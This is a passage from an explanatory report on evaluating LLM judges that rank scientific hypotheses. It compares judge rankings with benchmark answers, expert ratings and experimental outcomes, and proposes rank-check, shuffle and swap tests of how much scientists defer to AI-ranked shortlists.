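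A rise in a hypothesis's rating is more informative when some competitors stay the same throughout a run. In Co-Scientist, the experts' best guesses were fixed competitors, so a hypothesis that overtook one had gained on something outside the system's own output. But the same judge assesses both, and if it favours detail, a long proposal that is wrong could beat an expert's brief, correct guess. To find out whether the hypotheses are improving, somebody has to compare the ratings with a measure independent of the judge, such as known answers, experts' assessments or laboratory results.

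## Checking the ranking against experts and experiments

Comparing a ranking with known answers shows whether an LLM judge can recognise established findings, and comparing it with expert opinion shows whether the judge ranks candidates as scientists would. Only an experiment can show whether a candidate holds up. A judge may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An LLM judge that copied the views of ulcer specialists in the early 1980s would have agreed closely with experts but ranked Marshall and Warren's bacterial hypothesis near the bottom. Experiments later supported their hypothesis.

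### Known answers

Gottweis and colleagues checked Co-Scientist's Elo ratings against the answer key for the GPQA science questions. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4 percent of the time.

That percentage depends on the available answers as well as the ranking. If 75 percent of the answers in the pool were right, a random pick would be right almost as often. The rise in accuracy with rating is better evidence about the ranking, since it compares high-rated answers with low-rated ones.

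An exam question also differs from an open hypothesis because it has one right answer, and a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that a careful reader can find. Several of the sixty yeast explanations might be partly right, or none might be. A false explanation may contain no such mistake, because it describes a mechanism that yeast could have used but does not. Ranking hypotheses also requires judging whether an idea deserves two months of laboratory work, which an exam does not test.

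In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) used a test closer to research. For each of 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, they took a summary of the background, the research question and sixteen candidate hypotheses. One was the paper's own hypothesis, and the other fifteen were plausible alternatives that the benchmark treats as incorrect. They asked GPT-5 to rank its top five of the sixteen. It put the published hypothesis first for 16.6 percent of the papers, compared with 6.25 percent for a random order.

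The 16.6 percent figure makes the judge look worse than a pairwise test would, because the published hypothesis had to beat fifteen alternatives at once. If the judge's impressions follow bell curves, the figure corresponds to preferring the published hypothesis to a single alternative about 67 percent of the time. Keeping only the judge's top choice would still have discarded the published hypothesis for about five papers out of six.

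Rajwal and colleagues got better results by measuring how predictable each hypothesis was to a model given the background and the question, rather than asking a model for a verdict. One version of the score is the average of −log P over the hypothesis, where P is the probability that the model gave to each successive word or word fragment. The hypothesis with the lowest score ranks first. Across seven open models, this score and a variant based on the models' raw outputs put the published hypothesis first 33.0 percent of the time. The best of the fourteen combinations of model and score reached 53.1 percent, though choosing it after seeing the results makes that figure too favorable.

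That best result came from Llama 3.2 1B, and it would be surprising if such a small model were better than GPT-5 at recognising good science. The published hypothesis may follow more naturally from its paper's background section than the alternatives do, or the paper may have been in some models' training data. The benchmark also assumes that the published hypothesis was the right choice. One team pursued and published it, but one of the fifteen alternatives might have been just as worth testing.

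### Expert opinion

Robin's drug ranking agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking. Ghareeb and colleagues report that, on average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. With thirty drugs, two unrelated rankings would share an average of 3.3 of their top ten (10 × 10/30). Since expert comparisons had shaped the judge's prompt, the overlap mainly shows that the prompt captured those experts' preferences. It doesn't show how well the judge and the experts agreed on the top five, where the team stopped testing.

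The experts repeated their own verdicts only 61 percent of the time, which limits how closely any judge could match them. If an expert picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, two of her verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.61 when p is about 0.73. A judge that always chose her usual favourite would therefore match any one of her verdicts only about 73 percent of the time. The judge's own 88 percent consistency does not raise this limit.

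Honglin Bao and colleagues ran the largest comparison, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They extracted the central puzzle and its context from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Each author then received five of these hypotheses about their own paper, rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

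Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions and scale. The best judge was o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, but no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

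Pairwise comparison worked better than separate ratings, which supports its use in Co-Scientist and Robin. Bao and colleagues tested 5,000 pairs in which one scientist had rated both hypotheses. When they converted each judge's separate ratings into a preference, it matched the scientist's in only 30 to 55 percent of pairs, partly because judges often gave both hypotheses almost the same score. When they asked judges directly which hypothesis was better, the figure was 53 to 61 percent, still only slightly better than chance.

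They then trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to judge hypotheses using the scientists' preferences. In biology, its choices matched the scientists' on 69 percent of pairs for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability, with similar results in social science. For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper 61 percent of the time across 46 conferences. Those reviewers were judging papers rather than hypotheses, so the model's higher agreement rate is only suggestive.

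A version of the judge trained only on novelty agreed with scientists about which of two hypotheses was more feasible 41 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Scientists therefore tended to judge the more novel hypothesis less feasible. So a system's default criteria can determine which of two hypotheses ranks higher, even when the judge applies every criterion as an expert would.

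The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher for probability than her others, her willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher. An extra point for feasibility added only about 0.13, and an extra point for novelty about 0.12. The preference for probable hypotheses was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed biomedical experiments cost more.

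Highly cited scientists were also less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. All the respondents knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so their reluctance may partly be a reaction to the source. A judge that predicted willingness perfectly would reproduce both tendencies and often rank a safe idea above one more worth pursuing.

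### Why the agreement figures differ

More recent results look much better for AI judges. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 ideas for AI research on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness. The ideas covered twelve fields and were generated by six AI systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of five judges, at 0.43.

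Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found something similar with GPT-5.5. They asked 50 people with graduate training to compare pairs of research reports that an automated system had written after running experiments. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68 percent of judgements, while experts agreed with each other on 58 percent. With only ten pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement with experts runs from 54 to 80 percent.

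Some of these studies report correlations and others report how often the judge and the expert order a pair the same way, so their results are hard to compare. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the judge and the expert put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. At r = 0.59 this is 0.5 + 0.631/3.142, or 70 percent. The table uses this formula where a study gives only a correlation.

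| Judge and task | Reported agreement with experts | Share of pairs in the expert's order | Share for two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues: prompted judges rating hypotheses | Correlation of at most 0.35 | At most 61% | 61%, for conference papers |
| Bao and colleagues: prompted judges comparing hypotheses | 53–61% of pairs | 53–61% | 61%, for conference papers |
| Bao and colleagues: trained judge, biology and social science | 62–69% of pairs | 62–69% | 61%, for conference papers |
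| Artiles and colleagues: GPT-5.5 comparing reports | 68% of judgements | 68% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B rating ideas | Correlation of 0.43 | 64% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra rating ideas | Correlation of 0.59 | 70% | 69% |

The gap between the studies is smaller on this scale. The best of the prompted judges in the large survey orders about six pairs in ten as a scientist would, and GPT-6 Astra orders seven in ten that way.

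Stronger models account for part of the difference. Liu and colleagues compared all five judges with the same experts on the same ideas, and agreement rose with the strength of the model, from 64 to 70 percent of pairs. The prompted judges in the survey, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are much older models than GPT-6 Astra. A biologist using a current system can probably expect better than 61 percent.

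The tasks also differ in ways that favour the newer result. In the survey, each scientist rated hypotheses about a puzzle they had spent months or years on. They knew of preliminary results and failed attempts that no judge could read about. All five hypotheses addressed the same puzzle, so they may have been close in quality. The 72 ideas covered a dozen fields and came from systems of differing strength, which makes good and bad ones easier to tell apart. They were also about AI research, where judging a proposal may depend less on laboratory experience than in biology.

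With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on one dimension has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.72, so the study by Liu and colleagues cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is at least as good a judge as an expert. GPT-6 Astra matches a typical expert if they compared its scores with each expert's in turn, but falls a little short if they compared them with the average of three experts. An average is less noisy than one expert's scores, and if experts correlate at 0.57 with each other, a fourth would correlate at about 0.67 with the average of the three.

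GPT-6 Astra had written all 72 ideas, so the test could not show whether it would judge a scientist's idea fairly. Soundness was the only dimension on which the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. It was also the dimension on which the experts agreed least.

Some of the highest agreement figures concern whole systems, which are much easier to rank than single hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues had experts and their LLM judge evaluate the same 1,500 comparisons between hypotheses from different models. The two rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The sixteen models form 120 pairs, so the rankings differed on the order of only six pairs.

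A mediocre judge can rank systems well because its errors tend to cancel out when its scores are averaged over many hypotheses. Suppose system A's hypotheses are on average half a standard deviation better than system B's, and a judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.35. Given one hypothesis from each system, the judge scores A's higher only 55 percent of the time. Given a hundred from each, it ranks A first on average score 89 percent of the time, provided its errors are independent. Averaging doesn't help the yeast biologist, because she is comparing two single hypotheses, the protein idea and the leaky membrane.

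Even rankings of systems were less reliable in biomedical science, the field that matters most for Co-Scientist and Robin. Zhong and colleagues found a tau of 0.53 there, compared with 0.97 in financial analysis, and the experts and the judge disagreed about 28 of the 120 biomedical pairs. They attribute the lower agreement to "interdisciplinary noise". The same three models were at the top of both rankings.

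These studies suggest that a strong current LLM judge agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert does, at least on AI research proposals. The evidence for biology is weaker and comes from older judges. A laboratory that used an LLM judge instead of a colleague for the first screening might lose little agreement. However, two colleagues who agree on seven pairs in ten would often produce different shortlists.

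### Experimental outcome

Agreement with experts is useful only so far as experts can tell which ideas will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having 43 researchers each carry out one idea for research on language models, assigned at random within topics the researcher had chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the results without knowing where each idea came from.

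Before the experiments, experts gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. Experts initially rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0, but reviewers who saw the results rated their effectiveness at 4.1. The human ideas scored 4.8 both times. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure used in both rounds, although the final difference between the groups was not significant when each idea was treated as one data point.

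Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so researchers carried out both low-scoring and high-scoring ideas. In most cases the early scores correlated only weakly with the later ones, and for the excitement scores of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the early scores may still have some predictive power. But the results suggest that experts who read a proposal are poor at predicting how the project will turn out, particularly when AI wrote the proposal.

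The outcomes were reviewers' scores of finished projects. These scores can still be unfair, but they are much closer to what a laboratory cares about than a score for a proposal. The early scores came from human experts, so the study tests expert judgment, the standard used in the previous comparisons, and not an LLM judge.

If expert ratings predict outcomes poorly, a judge that only tracks expert opinion will also predict them poorly. Suppose expert ratings correlate with outcomes at 0.3, and such a judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.59. Its correlation with outcomes is then 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.18. In the pool of 1,000 candidates used earlier to calculate narrowing, its ranking would keep the best candidate in the top ten about 4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent at a correlation of 0.6. A judge could do better if its scores reflected useful information that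 experts miss, which is possible for a model trained on far more papers than they have read. Detecting that advantage would require comparing its scores with outcomes, because a comparison with experts counts every disagreement as an error.

### The untested rejects

The Robin and leukaemia teams both tested only drugs from the top of a ranked list. Successes in such tests show that the system proposed some good candidates, but not that it ranked them above worse ones, because nobody knows how the candidates below the cut-off would have done.

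Testing only the top-ranked drugs can't show whether the ranking did better than chance. Suppose a team tests the top five of thirty drugs and three work. If those three are the only drugs on the list that work, the ranking was excellent. But if 18 of the thirty would have worked, five drugs chosen at random would also have produced three successes on average, and 15 good drugs remain untested.

Comparing candidates within the shortlist does very little to check the ranking. In the pool of 1,000, the first and tenth candidates differ by about 0.9 standard deviations in the judge's score. If the score correlates with quality at 0.3, their expected quality differs by about 0.27 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between candidates. A team could therefore test all ten, find no relation between rank and success, and still have a ranking useful across the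 whole pool.

When scientists choose from the shortlist, as the oncologists did, any success is partly due to their judgement. Gary Peltz chose two liver drugs himself, and both failed, which allows a limited comparison between the system's choices and an expert's. But he was only one expert, and his two drugs came from outside the ranked list.

Testing a few rejects provides only limited information. If three of the top five drugs worked and one of five randomly chosen rejects did, a gap at least that large in the ranking's favour would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time even if the ranking were useless. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60 and 20 percent, a team would need to test about 23 drugs from each group. If none of five rejects worked, the true success rate among rejects could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual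 95 percent confidence level.

These numbers help explain why published tests mostly cover top-ranked candidates. A laboratory that can run only five experiments has little reason to use half of them on candidates it expects to fail, but researchers need results from those candidates to learn how well their ranking methods work.

Artiles and colleagues came closer than the laboratory studies. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring concepts and built research ideas from combinations of three. Their method scored every combination and kept the best. Claude and Gemini chose combinations from the same list, and a fourth set was drawn at random. A single model wrote up all the combinations as proposals. An automated research system then ran experiments on ten ideas from each of the four sources.

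Before any experiments, ten human raters gave the random ideas an average of 3.75 for overall quality, slightly above Gemini's 3.68 and below the 4.03 of both Claude and the paper's method. After the experiments, GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs, and the random ideas clearly did worst. On a scale from 0 (last place) to 1 (first place), they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.50 for Gemini's ideas, 0.57 for Claude's and 0.63 for those from the paper's method. Some form of selection evidently helped, and the raters' scores did not reflect how much.

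The result is a limited check on the ranking. A language model ran the experiments and another judged the reports, so no independent measurement established whether an idea had worked. The random ideas were also drawn from the whole ranking, not from the bottom. Two of the researchers founded the company that funded the work and develops tools of this kind. Still, including a random group let the researchers see a difference they would have missed by testing only their own top-ranked ideas.

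### What a judge tends to favour or remove

Average accuracy matters less if a judge's errors all fall on the same kind of hypothesis. Researchers have measured some of these biases on hypotheses or research proposals, while others are extrapolated from related tasks.

The clearest measured tendency of LLM judges is to rate AI-written hypotheses above scientists' own. Bao and colleagues had LLM judges rate the novelty of the scientists' hypotheses and of AI-generated ones for the same puzzles. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 and the scientists' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. No experts rated both sets, so the AI hypotheses might have been more novel, but nothing in the survey supports that. If the gap is a bias, it affects scientists who enter their own ideas in a system like Co-Scientist, because a similar kind of judge compares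 their ideas with the AI's.

Longer and more detailed proposals also score higher on some criteria. Liu and colleagues had their system expand short idea summaries into full research plans without changing the core idea. In the multi-agent workflow, average soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, and a measure of proposal quality rose from 79.4 to 82.2 out of 100. Contribution scores hardly changed, and importance scores fell slightly. The expansion added technical details and sometimes new evidence, so the result shows a preference for fuller proposals, not for padding. A ranking that gives weight to soundness would therefore favor a hypothesis the system has developed over an equally good one it has left as a sketch.

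Bao and colleagues found that rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed judges' preferences when they compared hypotheses directly. The evidence for position bias is less direct. Rajwal and colleagues cite earlier work on it in LLM judges but do not measure it. It is reasonable to expect the bias in hypothesis rankings, but its size there is uncertain.

Leniency affects the review steps before any pairwise comparison. In the scientific fields that Zhong and colleagues studied, 95 to 98 percent of the judge's scores were at least 4 out of 5. Co-Scientist's wide search for cancer drugs used a review score of 4 out of 5 as one of its two thresholds. A judge that lenient would have removed almost nothing, and the other threshold would have done nearly all the filtering. However, Co-Scientist used a different model and different scoring instructions, so its review threshold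 may have been stricter than this suggests.

Null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, may be missing before the ranking starts. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, only 0.8 percent of papers proposed one, and all 26 models did so less often than the scientists. In 90.6 percent of the cases where scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Neither web search nor giving the models more of the paper closed the gap.

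This could matter to the yeast biologist. If everyone assumes that heat damages a certain protein in the first strain, the most useful hypothesis might be that it doesn't. The measurements concern generating hypotheses, so it is an inference that a judge also marks null hypotheses down. That inference seems plausible, since the models learned from a literature in which researchers rarely publish null results.

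Bao and colleagues also found that the share of medicine and social science abstracts without any null statement had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They do not claim that AI caused the rise. Researchers may have moved towards questions with large datasets, where non-significant results are rarer.

Critics of automated ranking worry most that it will filter out unfamiliar research directions, and the evidence for this comes from several related tasks. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study in which LLM reviews of finished papers focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews did. A model that ranked hypotheses with the same emphasis would undervalue unusual ones, but reviewing a finished paper differs from ranking an untested idea.

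Artiles and colleagues got a more striking result, although their ranking came from a small model trained on papers rather than an LLM judge. They trained the model only on work published before 2025 and used it to rank 1,143,135 combinations of three concepts by how well the concepts fitted together. Of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, 762 were in the top 10,000, which was less than 1 percent of the list. That is about 36 times as many as would be expected by chance.

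Nearly all of those successes combined concepts that had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The top 10,000 contained 733 of the 1,013 such combinations, or 72 percent, and 29 of the 1,411 new ones, or 2 percent. When the researchers changed the score to reward combinations that existing authors were unlikely to think of, the list included 40 of the new combinations but lost more than 300 of the previously combined ones.

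## Testing whether the scientist's selection changes what gets tested

We can't tell from a ranking's accuracy how much the scientist adds to it. She might approve whatever comes first, or she might choose so independently that the order hardly matters. Asking her may not settle this, because people can misjudge their own influence. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who used generative AI at work. The recruiters believed they had the final say, yet they also described AI tools that defined job requirements, drew up interview rubrics and summarised interviews. The tools had therefore shaped the information recruiters used to compare applicants.

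Three tests give better evidence than scientists' own reports. The easiest is a rank check, which compares a scientist's picks with the order in which the system displayed the candidates. A shuffle test changes the display, and a swap test replaces the ranking stage or the scientist. None requires laboratory work, because they measure only which hypotheses the scientist selects. No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a system that ranks hypotheses, so the available evidence comes from related tasks.

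### The rank check

If a scientist picks n candidates from a ranked list of N without regard to rank, the mean rank of her picks has an expected value of (N + 1)/2 and a standard deviation of √((N + 1)(N − n)/(12n)). For five picks from thirty, the expected value is 15.5 and the standard deviation is √(31 × 25/60), or about 3.6. Such picks would have a mean rank of 8 or lower only about 2 percent of the time. If she chose the candidates ranked 1, 4, 6, 9 and 15, their mean rank of 7 would suggest that her picks follow the ranking.

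The team using Robin tested the top five of thirty ranked drugs in its first round, so the mean rank was 3, the lowest possible. Five drugs picked at random would have a 1 in 142,506 chance of matching that. The oncologists in Co-Scientist's leukaemia test also chose five drugs from thirty, so anyone who has the ranks of those five can compare their mean with random selection in the same way.

The check works poorly on short lists. The yeast biologist picked the third and seventh of ten candidates, a mean rank of 5, while random picks would average 5.5. Even if she had picked the top two, chance alone would produce that result once in 45 selections. Pooling eight such lists reduces the standard deviation of the average rank from 1.9 to 0.7, so an average below about 4 would be hard to attribute to chance.

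A mean can also hide a pattern. Picks at ranks 1, 2, 3, 29 and 30 average 13, which looks unremarkable. Such picks could occur because some people read lists from the bottom. *Last but not Least* (2010) examined the daily announcements of new papers on arXiv, an online repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Papers near the end of an announcement gained extra readers and citations, as did those near the beginning. Plotting the ranks as well as averaging them is therefore worthwhile.

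The scientist's picks may have a low mean rank because she agrees with the list, not because she deferred to it. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas and those of experts. If a scientist's judgement correlated that strongly with an AI judge's across thirty candidates, and she picked her five favourites without seeing the ranking, her picks would still have a mean rank of about 8 on average.

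*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) contains an accidental example of the same ambiguity. People answered questions from GPQA, the science test that Gottweis and colleagues used to check Co-Scientist's ratings, and the interface always listed the correct answer first. They chose the first option 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent on other tests with shuffled options. They may have picked it out of habit or because they knew it was correct.

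A large sample does not by itself separate the effect of a recommendation's position from the effect of its quality. Users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) treats this drop only as descriptive evidence, because the platform had not randomised the order and the top recommendations may have been better.

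### The shuffle test

A laboratory can test whether scientists follow the system's ranking or independently agree with it by showing them the same shortlist in a random order, without ranks, ratings or the judge's comments. Each scientist should get a different order, so that a habit of reading from the top does not favour the same candidates every time. For each pick, the laboratory records its position on the screen and the rank the system had assigned.

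Suppose ten scientists each choose five drugs from a ranked list of thirty, and their picks have a mean rank of 5. Another ten choose from shuffled lists without seeing the ranking, and their picks have a mean rank of 9. Random picks would average 15.5, so the shift from 15.5 to 9 reflects agreement with the judge, and the further shift from 9 to 5 reflects the effect of showing the drugs in ranked order. The standard error is roughly 3.6/√10, or 1.1, for each group's mean and about 1.6 for the difference between the groups, so a gap of four ranks is unlikely to be chance. If the picks from shuffled lists also had an average screen position of 11 instead of 15.5, the scientists would be favouring the drugs they read first, even though the order was random.

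Scientists may pick the top-ranked candidates because they defer to the AI judge or because they agree that those candidates are good. The shuffle test distinguishes the two by showing scientists the list in random order without scores. If they pick the same candidates, they agree with the judge. This doesn't prove that the ranking is good, since a scientist and a judge can make the same mistake.

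Hiding the scores may not hide the ranking completely. Co-Scientist rewrites its top-ranked hypotheses, so these may be longer or more polished than the rest, which could influence a scientist's choice. To limit this, a laboratory could summarize every hypothesis in the same length and format.

A laboratory with too few scientists for two groups can have each scientist choose before she sees the ranking, and then let her revise her picks. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this sequence with workers who received AI recommendations. If the recommendation had come first, nobody could have told whether a matching answer was the worker's own. Counting revised picks measures the ranking's influence directly, but probably underestimates it, because people may be reluctant to abandon a choice they have just made.

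### What people do with ranked lists and AI advice

The most relevant evidence on order comes from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). In each of two rounds, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in shuffled order. One idea appeared in both rounds, and its position had no significant effect on its rating. However, a study of 63 people could miss a small effect. Participants also had to score every idea on nine scales, which requires closer reading than a scientist might give thirty candidates when choosing only five.

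Order matters more when people skim. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied the weekly list of new working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The order was effectively random, yet papers listed first were about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The study suggests that busy readers concentrate on the first few entries. In a VoxEU article, the researchers propose randomising the order as a simple remedy. A scientist presumably thinks harder about choosing an experiment than about opening a paper, so order may affect her final selection less. It could still determine which candidates she reads properly.

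Simulated scientists would be a poor substitute for real ones in these tests. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people showed stronger position bias than AI agents when choosing songs independently.

Displayed recommendations also affect choices. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons. Lane and colleagues report that evaluators with AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than those who worked alone. The effect was largest when the AI recommended rejection. Showing the AI's reasons increased reliance on it, although explanations are supposed to help people spot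 bad advice.

According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the innovations were entries in a competition on global health equity, GPT-4 gave the advice, and only 72 of the evaluators were experts. Specialists might be more resistant to advice about their own subject. But the task was close to a scientist's, since the evaluators screened many early proposals. If scientists react the same way, a low displayed score may influence them more than a high one.

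Hiring experiments have found very large effects under more artificial conditions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes per job to choose three of five applicants to interview. The researchers matched the main résumés for quality and simulated an AI that favoured white or non-white applicants. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. With a biased AI, they chose the favoured group up to 90 percent of the time.

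Because the résumés were evenly matched, participants had little reason to overrule the AI. A scientist usually knows more about her candidate hypotheses and has more to lose from a bad choice, so the 90 percent figure should not be applied to research. The result is more relevant to hypotheses she finds hard to tell apart, such as those near a cut-off, where seeing a rank might be enough to settle her choice.

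Advice can change a person's decision by giving them useful information, so influence does not always mean deference. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,108 job applicants to recruiters who did or did not see a report from an AI-led interview. Every applicant had completed the interview, so the groups differed only in what the recruiters saw. Hiring managers who did not know which group an applicant came from passed 46 percent of those shortlisted with the report and 29 percent of those shortlisted without it.

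The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is wide, roughly 1 to 34 percentage points, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the recruitment platform. The experiment still shows how an AI system could change people's choices by informing them, since the interview gave recruiters evidence that was missing from the résumés. For a scientist, the nearest equivalent is a literature review that uncovers a relevant paper. A bare rank gives her only the judge's opinion, so this result offers less reason to welcome a rank's influence on her choices.

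### The swap test

The rank check and the shuffle test cover only the candidates on a shortlist. To measure the effect of the cut-off, a laboratory has to use a different ranking stage to produce a different shortlist. In a swap test, the laboratory keeps the pool of candidates fixed. It first replaces the ranking stage while keeping the same scientist, then replaces the scientist while keeping the same ranking stage. It counts how many selected hypotheses change, which directly applies the criterion of counterfactual dependence.

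Suppose the yeast biologist and a colleague each choose five hypotheses from a shortlist of ten. Either the current judge or a replacement selects the shortlist from the same sixty candidates. In this invented data, each letter is a hypothesis, and the last two columns show how many of the five picks change.

| Case | Biologist, current judge | Colleague, current judge | Biologist, replacement judge | Colleague, replacement judge | Changed by swapping the judge | Changed by swapping the scientist |
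|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking stage decides | A B C D E | A B C D F | A P Q R S | A P Q R T | 4 | 1 |
| The scientist decides | A B C D E | A P Q R S | A B C D F | A P Q R T | 1 | 4 |
| Both matter | A B C D E | A B P Q R | A B S T U | A P S V W | 3 | 3 |

When the ranking stage determines what gets tested, the biologist and her colleague pick nearly the same hypotheses from any given shortlist. They may have similar standards, or they may both take whatever is near the top. The swap test cannot distinguish these explanations, but a shuffle test, which changes the order of the shortlist, can.

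When the scientist decides what gets tested, the two judges must have produced similar shortlists, since at least seven hypotheses (A, B, C, D, P, Q and R) appeared on both. The result holds only for these two judges, because a third judge with different criteria might have excluded most of the seven, and the same scientists would then have had much less influence.

Credit is harder to divide when the outcome depends on both the judge and the scientist. Hypotheses V and W reach the laboratory only if the replacement judge ranks the candidates and the colleague chooses from the shortlist, so neither change alone would have led to either experiment.

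These counts need a baseline, because a scientist may choose differently on another day. When Zhang and colleagues had researchers rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, the reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. A laboratory should therefore repeat some selections with the same scientist and rerun the same judge. If one pick in five changes in a repeat, a swap that also changes one pick in five has had no detectable effect.

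One research goal is too few for a reliable comparison. If two picks in five typically change, the number of changed picks has a standard deviation of about 1.1 across goals. With ten goals, the standard error is about 0.35 for the average and about 0.5 for the difference between a swap and its baseline. Differences smaller than about one pick in five would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise.

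A scientist who has already read one shortlist will remember it when she reads the next, which could hide the effect of a new judge. To avoid this, the laboratory randomly assigns comparable scientists to two groups, one for each judge, and checks whether scientists who used the same judge agree with each other more than scientists who used different judges. Both groups should cover the same range of specialities, since scientists tend to prefer ideas like their own.

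Random assignment matters because letting people choose their own conditions can distort the comparison. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could consult or skip a list of AI recommendations. Recruiters often decided based on how difficult a job seemed and which industry it was in, so differences between the resulting lists of applicants could come from the jobs as well as the recommendations.

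Comparing how well the selected hypotheses turn out can fail to reveal the AI's influence on the selection. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations made people more inclined to answer yes without affecting their overall performance.

A laboratory that also wants to know whether a swap improved the selection may not be able to rely on an LLM judge. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave teams of three people 15 minutes with an AI assistant, either while they collected product ideas or afterwards, while they selected and developed them. Experts rated the late-access teams' work 0.62 standard deviations lower, but a panel of ten language models did not detect the difference. Teams with early access had about 20 ideas to compare and kept fewer than three. Teams with late access started selecting with about four, then often added new ideas without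 comparing them properly. A swap test should therefore also keep the timing the same, so that every scientist has all her candidates before she starts choosing.

Two studies of research ideas come close to running half of a swap test, because they compare the results of different ranking methods. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 ideas for each researcher, and an LLM evaluator chose the top six. They then adjusted its scoring to match the researchers' earlier ratings and had it choose again from the same 100. On average, it chose only 2.78 of the original six again. After accounting for changes in the researchers' standards, Zhang and colleagues found that the new selection did not improve ratings.

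In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a model matched scientists' preferences more often when it compared hypotheses directly than when it rated them separately. A laboratory could therefore replace its ranking stage while keeping the same model, by changing how the model judges hypotheses.

In the other study, *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026), human reviewers and four AI judges ranked 70 student proposals that addressed 20 research questions about language technology and machine learning. Depending on the model, an AI judge agreed with the human panel about the best proposal for 30 to 60 percent of the questions, so replacing the panel with that judge would have changed the winner for the rest.

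Individual reviewers matched the panel's top choice 70 percent of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own ranking counted towards the panel's average. The 70 proposals were an original and a revised version from each of 35 teams. There were only 3.5 proposals per question on average, and the weakest AI judge did no better than a random pick would have. The people and the AI judges ranked the proposals independently, so the comparison measures how much their preferences differ. It is unknown how many reviewers would have made the same first choice if they had seen the AI's ranking beforehand.

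## Designing a shortlist that leaves the choice with scientists

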